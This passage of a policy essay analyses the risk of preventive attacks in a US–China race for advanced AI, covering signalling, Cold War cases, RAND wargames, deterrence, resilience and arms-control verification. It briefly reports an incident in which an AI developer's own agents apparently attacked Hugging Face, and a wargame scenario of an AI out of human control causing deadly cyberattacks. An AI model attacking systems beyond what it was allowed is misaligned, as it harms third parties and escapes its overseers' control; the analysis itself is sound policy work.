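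Although he does not say so, his figures also imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down, which is the most likely route from sabotage to a major war. The chance of an effective attack is 70 per cent of 60 per cent, or 42 per cent, and the United States does not back down in two-fifths of those cases. Someone who shares Fearon's doubts that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence should start with a lower figure for the first premise. At 40 per cent, the chance that MAIM works as described falls to 14 per cent, and the chance that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down falls to about 10 per cent.

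## Judging what a rival intends

Delaney's 70 per cent depends partly on what China expects the United States to do with superintelligence. British submarines carry enough nuclear warheads to destroy America's largest cities, yet American leaders are not afraid of them, though they would be if the submarines were North Korean.

Suppose a rival is about to pull ahead. If it is hostile and would exploit its new strength to the full, the weaker state loses L. If it is benign, it will still bargain harder, as Fearon expects of any stronger state, and the weaker state loses a smaller amount, l. Let h be the chance that the rival is hostile, and c the cost of a preventive attack that is certain to work. Attacking is worthwhile if

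hL + (1 − h)l > c

If L is 0.3, l is 0.05 and c is 0.1, the weaker state attacks when it puts the chance of hostility above 20 per cent. It would attack even a benign rival if c were below 0.05, and would not attack even a certain enemy if c were above 0.3. The rival's intentions therefore matter most when c is between these values, as it may be for a cyberattack that the victim will probably answer in kind. They matter less for a nuclear war, which is too damaging to the attacker in any case, and for sabotage that would bring the attacker so little harm that a government might try it against almost anyone.

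A hostile government might also leave a weakened rival alone. Delaney points out that crushing China could hurt the United States even if it had a decisive advantage. It would lose trade, divert resources from its own growth, and risk some of its cities if any Chinese nuclear weapons survived. But Chinese leaders would be relying on an American calculation that they could not influence, and Delaney doubts that any promise made beforehand would bind the United States once it had that advantage.

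### Cheap talk and costly signals

A government that plans to exploit its strength has good reason to deny it, so its rival can learn very little from a peaceful speech. It can learn more from a costly signal, which is an action that a hostile state would lose much more by taking than a benign state would. In a 1997 article on signalling, Fearon distinguished two ways to make a signal costly. A government can sink costs, by taking a loss now that it cannot recover, or tie its hands, by ensuring that it will suffer a loss later if it breaks its word. He was writing about threats, but the same distinction applies to promises.

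The table shows how much a rival's message should change the mind of an observer who initially sees a 50 per cent chance that the rival is hostile.

| Message | Benign states that would send it | Hostile states that would send it | Chance of hostility after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A promise of peace | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| A concession that is awkward for a hostile state | 90% | 50% | 36% |
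| A concession that ruins a hostile state's plans | 90% | 15% | 14% |

*Illustrative calculation.*

Only the last message brings the chance of hostility below the 20 per cent threshold in the example above. Refusing to make that concession is also evidence, and raises the chance to 89 per cent.

A gesture can show that a state is benign only if making it would hurt a hostile state more. Suppose that being trusted is worth 10 to a benign state and 15 to a hostile one, which can take advantage of the trust. If a gesture would set both back by 8, both will make it. If it would set both back by 12, only the hostile state will. A gesture that sets both back equally therefore can't single out the benign state. But if it would set a benign state back by 5 and a hostile one by 20, only the benign state will make it. The best candidates are gestures that give up things an aggressor would need.

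Andrew Kydd applied this logic to the end of the Cold War in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed about twice as many missiles as the United States. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut 500,000 troops and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A Soviet government that still hoped to invade West Germany would have needed those divisions. Kydd argues that such concessions reassured Western governments because an expansionist state would not have made them.

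### How governments read each other

In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo compared this theory with what officials wrote at the time. She studied British assessments of Nazi Germany, and American assessments of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. Leaders relied heavily on their existing beliefs and on vivid impressions, especially from meeting the other leader. Intelligence agencies inferred intentions mainly from the rival's weapons, which they had the staff to count and were used to counting. Neither group consistently gave costly signals the weight that the theory assigns them.

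Personal impressions can be badly wrong. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man who would keep his word. Reagan judged Gorbachev much more accurately. By May 1988, he had largely stopped thinking of the Soviet Union as an evil empire. This was after the missile treaty and the start of the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan but before the troop cuts, so the timing fits both Kydd's explanation and Yarhi-Milo's.

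If Keren Yarhi-Milo's findings carry over to AI, intelligence analysts in Washington and Beijing will judge the other side by its chips and data centres, while the two presidents will judge it by how their meetings went. Chips are a poor guide to intentions because hospitals and armies use the same ones.

### Washington and the Chinese bomb, 1963–64

In the early 1960s American leaders thought that nuclear weapons might transform the power of China, a hostile state that was developing them. William Foster, who ran the US arms control agency, recalled President Kennedy musing about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy China's nuclear facilities. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later said that this had been only talk. But Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, show from declassified documents that Kennedy's officials sounded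 out Moscow about joint action, considered a raid by commandos from Taiwan, and asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to plan a conventional air attack. The attack would have needed so many flights that the Chiefs proposed looking at nuclear weapons instead. An "accidental drop" on the Chinese facilities also came up, according to a June 1963 diary entry published in the National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014).

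Kennedy feared that a Chinese nuclear test could be the worst event of the decade, but for his first two years in office nobody in his government had thoroughly analysed what China would do with a bomb. Some estimates were extreme. A Defense Department report quoted in The Irish Times' *Military action to curb China's power debated* said planners would have to think of "a possible 100 million deaths" whenever a serious conflict with China threatened. Mao's aims were modest. He had started the programme during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan because he believed that even a few weapons would raise China's standing, and later American nuclear deployments on Taiwan strengthened this belief.

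Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, wrote the first long study of the question in 1963. He noted that American forces could devastate China while China could not reach the United States, so Chinese leaders would be very unlikely to use nuclear weapons unless their own territory was under serious attack. He also thought that China's military policy had been prudent, whatever its leaders said. He expected them to use the bomb to impress and unsettle their neighbours, which Washington could counter by reassuring its allies. Robert Komer of the White House staff immediately saw that if China was going to stay cautious, there was less reason to attack it.

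The following April, Johnson (1964) concluded in *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* that a Chinese nuclear capability was not important enough to justify great political damage or high military risks. He estimated that an attack would put the known sites out of action for perhaps four or five years, after which Washington would have to decide whether to attack again under worse conditions. A more lasting result would require destroying laboratories, which aerial photographs could not identify, and probably killing scientists. Burr and Richelson note that Johnson also objected in his papers that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases and would probably rebuild underground.

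His doubts about the intelligence were justified. He assumed there was a plutonium reactor at Baotou, but the plant there was preparing uranium for enrichment. China was building its reactor at Jiuquan. The first Chinese bomb used enriched uranium, which startled American analysts.

In September 1964 Henry Rowen of the Defense Department criticised Johnson's view as "excessively cheery". A report by Komer, which the State Department later published alongside McCone (1964), *Memorandum for the Record*, summarises the debate. Rowen conceded that China would not suddenly become aggressive, but asked his colleagues to think 15 years ahead, because the Soviet Union had grown enormously in the 15 years since its first test. He thought that a limited air attack would set China back two to five years and discourage it from rebuilding. Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of planning, replied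 that nuclear weapons make states more cautious, and that the Soviets had advanced less after acquiring them than before.

Rowen was nearly right about the missiles. China tested one at full intercontinental range in 1980, 16 years later. But it never used its arsenal to cover a major war of conquest. Johnson's forecast was good but not perfect, because China was not always cautious. In 1969 its troops ambushed Soviet border guards.

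On 15 September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers tentatively decided against an unprovoked American attack but left open joint action with Moscow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. McCone, the CIA director, recorded that Secretary of State Dean Rusk did not think it important to know the exact date of the test, because he couldn't think of any political action he would take. China exploded its bomb on 16 October.

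The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) probably gives Robert Johnson's analysis too much credit. Bundy remained attracted to force after the study had circulated, but Moscow would not cooperate, and the president was running for re-election and did not want a confrontation. The study removed the main argument for using force despite these obstacles. Its judgement of Chinese intentions rested largely on incentives, since a weak nuclear power has to be careful whatever its leaders want. An equally reassuring study of AGI would have to show that the United States would still have to be careful after winning the race, which depends on whether China could still retaliate.

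### The Soviet war scare of 1983

In May 1981 Soviet leaders told KGB officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, and started an intelligence operation called RYAN to detect the preparations. Officers abroad had to look for signs such as lights burning late in defence ministries and unusual drives for blood donors. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was secretly working for Britain, many did not believe in the threat but reported the signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then took the reports as confirmation that an attack was being prepared.

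The KGB also used a computer model of relative power. According to a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews American intelligence, the model set American strength at 100, and a Soviet score of at least 60 counted as safe. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to about 45. In effect, Soviet analysts were inferring from their country's decline that the United States intended to attack.

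American actions in 1983 made this inference easier. Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire in March and announced a missile defence programme two weeks later. New American missiles that could reach Soviet command posts within minutes were due in West Germany in the autumn. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing everyone on board. From 7 to 11 November, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, advised against raising the American alert in response.

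Historians agree on most of these events but not on how frightened Soviet leaders were. In May 1984 American intelligence agencies judged that Moscow did not expect an imminent attack and was probably exaggerating its fear to influence Western opinion. The 1990 report instead concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. Nate Jones's *Able Archer 83* (2016) also treats the danger as real. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argues that Able Archer never brought the world close to war. He draws on East European archives to argue that Soviet intelligence knew it was an exercise and that RYAN was still half-built.

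Miles's case is stronger for the week of the exercise than for the whole period. The Soviet leaders' knowledge that NATO was holding an exercise is good evidence against panic in November, but they could still have feared an attack in the following years, and they continued a worldwide search for signs of one. Washington misjudged something on either account. Its intelligence agencies had satellites, intercepts and reports the British passed on from a spy inside the KGB's London station, yet six years later American reviewers still contradicted each other about whether the fear had been genuine. The need to reassure the Soviets had not been obvious to Reagan before that November, when he wrote in his diary that someone ought to tell them America had no intention of attacking.

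A Chinese or American intelligence service could easily build an AI version of RYAN, the Soviet programme that looked for signs of a coming nuclear attack. It would ask officers to report recruitment drives, secretive laboratories and new power lines, which nearly every AI company has. The service could reduce false alarms by also asking for evidence against an attack or a secret programme, and by finding out how often the alarming signs appear in ordinary times.

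### What Washington and Beijing say and do

A reader of official statements about AI would conclude that America wants to dominate other countries and China wants to help them. American statements often emphasise winning. An executive order of January 2025 made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and the White House called its July 2025 action plan *Winning the Race*. Chinese leaders talk more about sharing. In April 2025 Xi Jinping said that AI could be an international public good, and in July Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI.

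Public statements about AI are weak evidence of what the United States or China intends, because each has reasons to make them whatever its plans. Talk of dominance pleases American voters and investors, while talk of sharing suits China, which is behind and would gain most from shared technology. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) describes both governments as treating leadership in AI as a strategic imperative.

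A Chinese analyst also has to decide who speaks for America. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's formal recommendation for a "Manhattan Project for AGI", but the commission advises Congress and cannot start a programme. As SCSP's *AGI Memo* (2025) observed, the United States had no explicitly named national AGI programme at the beginning of 2025. SCSP, a think tank chaired by Eric Schmidt, urged the incoming Trump administration to fund several AGI "moonshots" at once, under the heading "Organize to Win". Two months later Schmidt co-wrote the paper on MAIM, which warned that a bid for dominance would provoke sabotage. The analyst could find either position in work linked to Schmidt and treat it as American strategy.

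Many American national security practitioners are more cautious than the official slogans suggest. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners. A majority put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would accept, and preferred a balance between speed and safety that leans towards caution. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against an AI race, supported the survey, and the respondents do not decide policy. Still, for a Chinese reader, the result is some evidence that an American government with a lead would face resistance at home to using it recklessly. The speech *DoD & AGI Preparedness* combines the two attitudes. It calls on the United States to dominate China in the economic and military contest, but treats superintelligence as a separate race that endangers both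 countries.

Actions say more than speeches, but most actions on AI have several possible motives:

| Action | What it might show about intentions | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Washington tightens chip controls (November 2026) | It wants a lasting lead | It fears specific military uses |
| Washington allows sales of some advanced Nvidia chips (2025) | It will accept a strong Chinese AI industry | Nvidia wants the revenue, and sales keep China dependent |
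| Beijing discourages firms from buying Nvidia's H20 chip (2025) | It does not think the next few months are decisive | It wants to protect Chinese chipmakers |
| Chinese companies give away strong models | China is not seeking a monopoly | Free models help a follower win users |
| Both governments open an AI dialogue | Both want to avoid a crisis | Talking costs little |

*The alternative explanations are judgements, and more than one may be true.*

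None of these comes close to the last row of the signalling table. American chip policy is particularly hard to interpret because it keeps changing. Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, allowed it again in July, announced in December that Nvidia could sell the stronger H200, and tightened controls again in November 2026. These reversals suggest that companies, officials and the president want different things. A planner who expects a single American intention will probably see one even if none exists.

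### Does Beijing expect AGI soon?

China's main policy documents give more space to using AI than to reaching AGI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Bloomberg reported in the same month that officials were urging companies to avoid Nvidia's H20 chip. If China's leaders expected the next 12 months to decide the balance of power, they would probably want every chip they could get.

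This fits both Mueller's suggestion in Kreps and colleagues that China may be content to let American companies reach AGI first and Delaney's impression that influential Chinese are more sceptical about large language models. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. A government that doubts AGI has no reason to attack until it changes its mind, which may happen abruptly, after the American lead has grown. A government that believes in AGI but plans to follow fast stays calm as long as it can copy, steal or rebuild the technology. If chip controls and better security at the laboratories prevented this, China might lose one of its main reasons for patience.

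There is also solid evidence that China is not indifferent to AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. SCSP names two Chinese institutes that openly aim at AGI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. It also points to Xi's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Some companies are at least as ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain to come and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal.

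These statements show that important people in China take AGI seriously. They do not show that the leadership expects AGI within a few years, or that it thinks the first country to build it will dominate the others. The belief about dominance matters more for the danger of war, and public documents contain the least evidence about it. If China were running a secret crash programme, its government would also want its public documents to look calm. Large purchases of smuggled chips, the diversion of computing power from companies to one state project, or the sudden disappearance of leading researchers from public life would be better evidence of such a programme than any speech. If the best Chinese laboratories kept publishing openly for a year or two, that would be reasonable evidence against it.

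### The Day After AGI exercises

RAND has tried to find out how American officials might make such judgements in a hurry. Its Day After AGI exercises simulate a meeting of the president's senior national security advisers. Each two-hour session has 10 to 16 participants, who react to a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, receive an update that usually makes it worse, and agree on advice for the president. RAND had held 52 sessions using nine scenarios by the time it published its first results in October 2025, according to Girven, a member of the team.

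*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second half, an American company says it has reached what it considers AGI and asks the government for support.

Participants who thought that AGI would give the first country a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. "Aggressive" covers a range of measures, including speeding up American projects and slowing down Chinese ones, so the finding does not show that participants wanted to attack Chinese laboratories. These participants were also more willing to consider measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.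 Those who worried most about threats to humanity were willing to trade some advantage for an understanding with China. Most participants wanted a quick way to check whether a first-mover advantage was real.

A second *Infinite Potential* report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario in which a huge cyberattack of unknown origin hits American vehicles, robots and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Participants considered an attack by China an act of war that called for moves to forestall further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan, but if an AI out of human control was responsible, they wanted China's help at once. They could not do both. Fear of further attacks also pushed them towards more aggressive responses before they knew whom to blame. A week later in the scenario, they learned that it was an AI. A president who had already mobilised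 against China would have alienated the most useful partner.

The people in the room were well informed but were not a sample of future decision-makers. In the four runs about the cyberattack there were 50 participants:

| Participants | Number |
|---|---|
| Current or former senior government principals | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 18 |
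| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 15 |

*Totals calculated from the figures of Smith and colleagues.*

Two-thirds of the participants in Two Moonshots were analysts, and one session had no principals. RAND ran another scenario, on AI-designed viruses, more often and with more people; a later *Infinite Potential* report describes ten sessions with 119 participants (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). More people would make the Two Moonshots results steadier, but would not solve the main difficulty in interpreting them, which is that RAND did not assign beliefs at random. People who are already hawkish about China may be more inclined both to believe in a first-mover advantage and to recommend tough measures, in which case changing that belief would not change their advice much. A better test would give half the groups a convincing report that the advantage will last and the other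 half an equally convincing report that it won't.

Participants also learn that Beijing has decided on a crash programme for AGI, which would be the hardest thing to establish in real life. They risk nothing in a two-hour game, and RAND says the purpose is to prepare officials, not to predict what they will do. The most important limitation is that Americans play the American government. The exercises offer a plausible account of how Washington might react to a Chinese crash programme, but if the United States is ahead, it is more urgent to understand how Beijing would react to an American one.

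## Discouraging attack by protection, threats and reassurance

A state that fears an attack on its AI projects can do a lot to discourage one without a treaty. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sorts the options into three approaches. The state can protect its projects so that an attack would probably fail (protect and preempt), threaten to retaliate (threaten and respond), or make restraint more attractive to the rival (reassure and reward).

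Each approach changes a different part of the attacker's calculation. Let s be the chance that an attack works, B what the attacker gains if it does, and k the cost of carrying it out. Let a be the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, and R the harm from retaliation that the attacker expects in that case. Attacking is worthwhile if

sB > k + aR

Protection lowers s and threats raise R. Reassurance lowers B, because a rival that finds the future it expects acceptable has less to gain from preventing it. Mueller notes that some attacks on AI would need very few resources, so even a tiny chance of success could justify them.

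| Chance that the victim identifies the attacker | Chance of success needed if B = 0.1 | Chance of success needed if B = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 11% | 22% |
| 50% | 51% | Never worthwhile |

*Illustrative calculation with k = 0.001 and R = 0.1.*

Protection alone would have to be almost perfect to stop an attacker who is sure of staying anonymous, and reassurance alone would hardly help. But if the victim has an even chance of identifying the attacker, halving B is enough to make any attack worse than not attacking.

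### Protect and preempt

Mueller lists four ways to make an attack less likely to succeed: intercepting it, hiding or disguising the target, hardening the target, and making the system easier to restore. Hardening means protecting data centres from missiles, software from hackers, and researchers from bribery or assassination. Restoring the system requires spare capacity, possibly in allied countries, and the means to rebuild. The Amazon data centres that drones hit in the Gulf were still offline half a year later, so spare transformers and cooling equipment might be as useful as thicker walls.

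A state pays for protection in advance, whether or not anyone attacks. Protection can also slow research. If security measures slow a laboratory's work by a tenth, the laboratory loses about five weeks a year, which is a lot for a country that leads by four months. Mueller points out that such delays look worst to the people who expect the most from reaching AGI first, although they also have the most to protect. In the United States, private companies would bear much of the cost, and the government has limited influence over them.

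An attacker can choose the weakest point, so a laboratory that can survive a missile is still vulnerable if a dishonest systems administrator could disable it. Redundancy helps because the attacker then has to succeed several times. If an attacker has an 80 per cent chance of stopping each of five laboratories, independently of the others, its chance of stopping all five is only 33 per cent. But if all five rely on the same supplier for an essential part, and the attacker has an 80 per cent chance of stopping that supplier, the figure goes back up to 80 per cent. Mueller recommends having teams play the attacker to look for such weaknesses, since the most important ones may not be obvious.

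The "preempt" part of this approach means destroying the rival's means of attack before it can use them. This might be legal if an attack is imminent, but Mueller notes that a preventive war usually isn't. If the United States or China tried this against the other, it could start the war it was meant to avoid.

### Threaten and respond

Threats cost less than protection for a state that already has strong armed forces. The United States already maintains, for other reasons, a military able to fight China, so it would not need to build a new one to threaten retaliation for an attack on its laboratories. A weaker state may also find retaliation easier than defence, which is one reason states rely on nuclear weapons.

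Threatening to damage the attacker's own AI projects may not be enough to deter an attack. A state that is losing the race might willingly accept that damage to set its rival back further, which Mueller compares to giving up a rook for the opponent's queen in chess. The victim would then have to threaten harsher punishment or target something else the attacker values, and the attacker may doubt that the victim would risk a wider war to carry out the threat.

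Nuclear threats partly avoid this problem, since even a small chance of nuclear war is frightening. They probably do a lot to discourage a large missile attack on American or Chinese data centres. But they can hardly deter someone from corrupting a training run, because nobody expects a nuclear response to that. The threshold for a nuclear response lies somewhere between the two, and Mueller thinks neither side knows in advance where.

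A government can make a smaller threat more credible by committing to it publicly, so that backing down would be embarrassing. It can also build its data centres near civilians, where an attack would be more likely to escalate. Proponents of MAIM want data centres far from cities because of this risk. A precise red line makes the threat clearer but lets a rival act just short of it. If Washington promised to retaliate for any sabotage that delayed a laboratory by a month, a rival could aim for a three-week delay and do the same the following year. Leaders also dislike limiting their own options, and Mueller observes that in the past decade American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats.

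### Finding out who did it

A country can retaliate only if it knows who attacked it. No country could bomb American data centres anonymously, but a cyberattack or a bribed employee is much harder to trace. Mueller adds that an attack small enough to hide will often achieve less, which limits the damage from this weakness in deterrence.

An accident in July 2026 showed how hard it can be to trace an attack. From 11 to 13 July, intruders attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, and the company disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

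A week after the attack ended, OpenAI discovered that its own systems were probably responsible. If Chinese AI agents had accidentally attacked an American laboratory, the Chinese government could truthfully have denied ordering it, but the US government would have had little reason to believe the denial.

The case is only a rough guide to sabotage between states. OpenAI published its findings, which a foreign intelligence service would not do. But American agencies would probably investigate a suspected Chinese attack with far more people and better sources than a private company has.

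Blaming the wrong country also weakens deterrence, because a threat works only to the extent that attacking makes punishment more likely. If a guilty rival has a 50 per cent chance of facing retaliation and an innocent one has a 20 per cent chance, attacking raises the rival's risk by only 30 percentage points. In the example above, with B at 0.1, this lowers the minimum chance of success that would justify an attack from 51 to 31 per cent. The risk of blaming the wrong country is a strong argument against retaliating quickly, and an even stronger one against automating retaliation to make the threat more credible.

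### Reassure and reward

If China welcomed American leadership in AI, the United States would have no Chinese attack to deter. Mueller calls this an ambitious goal for now and thinks reassurance may work better on other countries. But he warns against assuming that the present hostility will last, since both countries will change leaders, probably before anyone builds AGI.

The leading state could open some of its work to inspection, let its companies develop AI jointly with the rival's, or share the economic gains. It could also bring its allies into the project. Mueller suggests that even a group that excluded China might reassure Beijing somewhat if Beijing expected the allies to restrain Washington. The easiest step is to stop exaggerating what AGI will do for the first country to build it. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, Predd and colleagues found that participants who believed in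 a first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive action.

Rewards work best when they continue only as long as the recipient behaves well. A one-time gift of technology gives the rival no reason to behave well afterwards, and may make it better at attacking. If the leader instead provides access to a model and can cut it off, the rival has a continuing reason to behave well. But this arrangement doesn't restrain the leader, so the commitment problem remains. Beijing would have to worry that Washington would cut off access once it no longer needed China's goodwill.

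The leading country could restrain itself by remaining vulnerable to sabotage. China would have less to fear from false American promises if it could always disable American AI. Mueller says this works only if the rival believes it could do enough damage to deter misconduct. The United States would find this surprisingly hard to arrange, because its AI industry is large, has a lot of duplicate capacity and belongs to several companies, none of which is likely to agree to make itself easy to sabotage.

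A state racing hard to build AGI has particular trouble getting others to believe its reassurances. Observers look for actions that confirm what they already suspect, and they usually trust actions over words when the two differ. If a government promises to share AGI while tightening chip controls, they can treat the controls as evidence that the promise is insincere. Slowing down would not necessarily change their minds, because a rival could attribute the slower pace to technical trouble or a secret programme. Costly signals would do more to persuade them.

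### AGI Rideout

Frelinger and Mueller combine several of these measures in a strategy for the United States they call AGI Rideout. It aims to avoid disaster during the transition to advanced AI, whichever country gets there first, and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and get better at countering rivals' new military uses of AI. The strategy does not aim to slow AI down or to win the race.

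In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast interview, Mueller compares the transition to shooting rapids, where much of the task is staying upright and the current sets much of the pace. The term "rideout" comes from nuclear strategy, where it meant being able to absorb an attack without having to respond at once. In the 1950s both superpowers feared a surprise attack that would disarm them. By the late 1960s their forces were much harder to destroy, so leaders could afford to wait in a crisis. Frelinger, who began his career as a nuclear analyst, says time is an asset that the strategy lets leaders use.

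The comparison is helpful, but a surviving missile submarine can destroy cities however far ahead the enemy is, whereas a data centre that keeps running may still fall further behind each month. AGI Rideout therefore relies on Fearon being broadly right that AI will not overcome nuclear deterrence, or on leads staying short enough for the follower to adapt. If one country could turn a few months' lead into a lasting monopoly, resilience might only delay its rival's defeat.

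A different line of research at RAND suggests that coming second may be tolerable. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that a country's long-term gains depend on what is left after subtracting the damage from AI accidents and misuse. Suppose AI brings the leader benefits of 10 a year but causes damage of 4, while a more careful follower starts a year later with benefits of 10 and damage of 2. The follower draws level four years after the leader starts. Jackson is writing about accidents and misuse, not attacks by rivals, but a government that believed his argument would see less to gain from attacking the leader. The argument is much weaker if the leader's annual benefits grow quickly during its head start.

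AGI Rideout also does more to ease American fears than Chinese ones. Protecting American laboratories makes a Chinese attack less likely to work, but it doesn't make the American lead any less alarming to Beijing. The Cold War became calmer after both sides had forces that could survive a first strike. For the same to happen with AI, Washington would have to accept a China that could also ride out the transition.

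### Mazarr's alternative

Mazarr asks both countries to rule out attacking each other's AI projects. He calls his proposal Resilient Equilibrium and offers it as an alternative to MAIM, which relies on the threat of such attacks. He argues that peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to disarm the other, and that MAIM reverses this by requiring both sides to be ready to strike first.

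The United States and China would formally promise not to attack, explain their military posture, and work together on dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also show that it does not use new AI capabilities to subjugate others. It would gather as much intelligence as possible on foreign AI and keep investing so that it did not fall decisively behind. Most of the effort would go into making society more resilient, for example by protecting laboratories and preparing power companies and hospitals to keep working during disruption.

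Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others. Neither country would then face a single moment at which it had to attack or lose everything. He believes leaders will see this, though he accepts that a sudden threshold could change their minds. His proposal is therefore most convincing when the motive for a preventive attack is already weakest. In the dangerous case, where one country's lead grows quickly, the proposal depends on promises that he says are too weak to solve the problem alone.

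The promise not to attack would still have some value because it would make an attack more politically damaging and give officials who oppose one a commitment to cite. It would also restrict states less than a limit on AI itself. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint in developing frontier AI is the rational choice for each state, whereas Mazarr would let both continue developing it.

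The follower gives up more than the leader by making the same promise, because the option that the leader has little reason to use may be the follower's last way to prevent a permanent disadvantage. The two countries also come into conflict because neither wants to fall behind. To follow Mazarr's advice to keep up, China would need the advanced chips that American export controls are intended to deny it.

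| Approach | What it asks of the leading state | What it asks of the state behind |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Money and some of its lead | Money and time that it needs for catching up |
| Threats | Willingness to risk a wider war over limited sabotage | The ability to hurt a stronger rival |
| Reassurance | Openness, shared gains and restraint | Trust that the leader's restraint will last |
| AGI Rideout | Putting survival of the transition ahead of winning | Confidence that it can recover from coming second |
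| Resilient Equilibrium | A promise not to attack or dominate | A promise not to attack, even while losing ground |

*Rough judgements.*

### When protection looks like a bid for dominance

A government cannot protect its AI projects from attack as fully as possible and also leave them vulnerable to reassure a rival. Mazarr's proposal involves a version of this conflict, since he wants the United States to be open about its posture but to hide and disperse parts of its AI industry. The government could do both by revealing its policies and general capabilities while keeping locations and defences secret, although a suspicious rival may still want to know what is in the hidden buildings.

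A protective measure looks more alarming the less often a state with no plans for dominance would take it. Suppose a Chinese analyst puts the chance that Washington is preparing a bid for dominance at 30 per cent, then learns that it is moving its largest data centres underground. If 80 per cent of states preparing a bid would do this, but only 20 per cent of states that merely feared sabotage, the analyst's estimate should rise to 63 per cent. Backup copies and spare parts are much less revealing. If 90 per cent of states preparing a bid would have them, and so would 80 per cent of the others, the estimate should rise only to 33 per cent.

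Underground construction would also give China a deadline for attacking, because the work would take years and China could see its chance disappearing. A government that had been content to wait might decide that it no longer could. Backups, spare parts and better staff vetting improve protection in small steps, without creating an obvious last moment to attack.

Mueller finds several measures that improve protection without threatening anyone. Most forms of resilience do this, although they reduce efficiency. The ability to trace cyberattacks does too, and it would also help a country that was wrongly accused. Stronger protection against theft is harder to judge, because it makes sabotage more difficult but also removes one of China's reasons to be patient.

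## Designing verification that both sides can accept

A rival's promise to hold back on AI will not calm a frightened government that cannot check whether the rival is keeping it. Verification is the set of methods that parties to an agreement can use to detect each other's violations. Its designers have to choose which rule to check, what evidence would show a violation, who sees that evidence, and how soon they need it. These choices are political as well as technical, because monitoring that reassures one country may also show it what to attack in the other.

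### Why states refuse inspectors

Arms races, like wars, are puzzling because both sides should prefer a deal. Rivals that build up their forces often end up much poorer and no safer, yet they rarely make one. A state could end its rival's fear of cheating by letting inspectors go wherever they like, so that fear does not fully explain why deals are rare. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so often refuse such inspections.

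Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring must give a good chance of catching a cheat in time without revealing so much about a country's bases, weapons or leaders that the monitoring state would rather exploit this knowledge than keep the deal. Wider access makes cheating riskier but also exposes more secrets, which they call the transparency-security trade-off.

A simplified version of their model shows how the trade-off can rule out a deal. Let r be the chance that monitoring catches a breach in time, V what a state gains from a breach that nobody catches, and P what it loses when caught. Keeping the rule is better than breaking it if

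rP > (1 − r)V

If V is 0.3 and P is 0.1, r, the share of breaches caught, has to be above 75 per cent. Suppose satellites and spies alone would catch 40 per cent of breaches, and each further ten percentage points requires access that gives the monitoring state military knowledge worth 0.01. If the deal is worth 0.05 to that state, access can raise r to 90 per cent before the state would rather exploit that knowledge than keep the deal. Any level between 75 and 90 per cent then suits both sides. But if the knowledge gained from the same access is worth twice as much, r cannot go above 65 per cent, and no deal is possible.

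The monitored state would have nothing to fear from inspections if its rival could credibly promise not to use what the inspectors learned. Nobody can enforce that promise, so using verification to solve one commitment problem creates a second.

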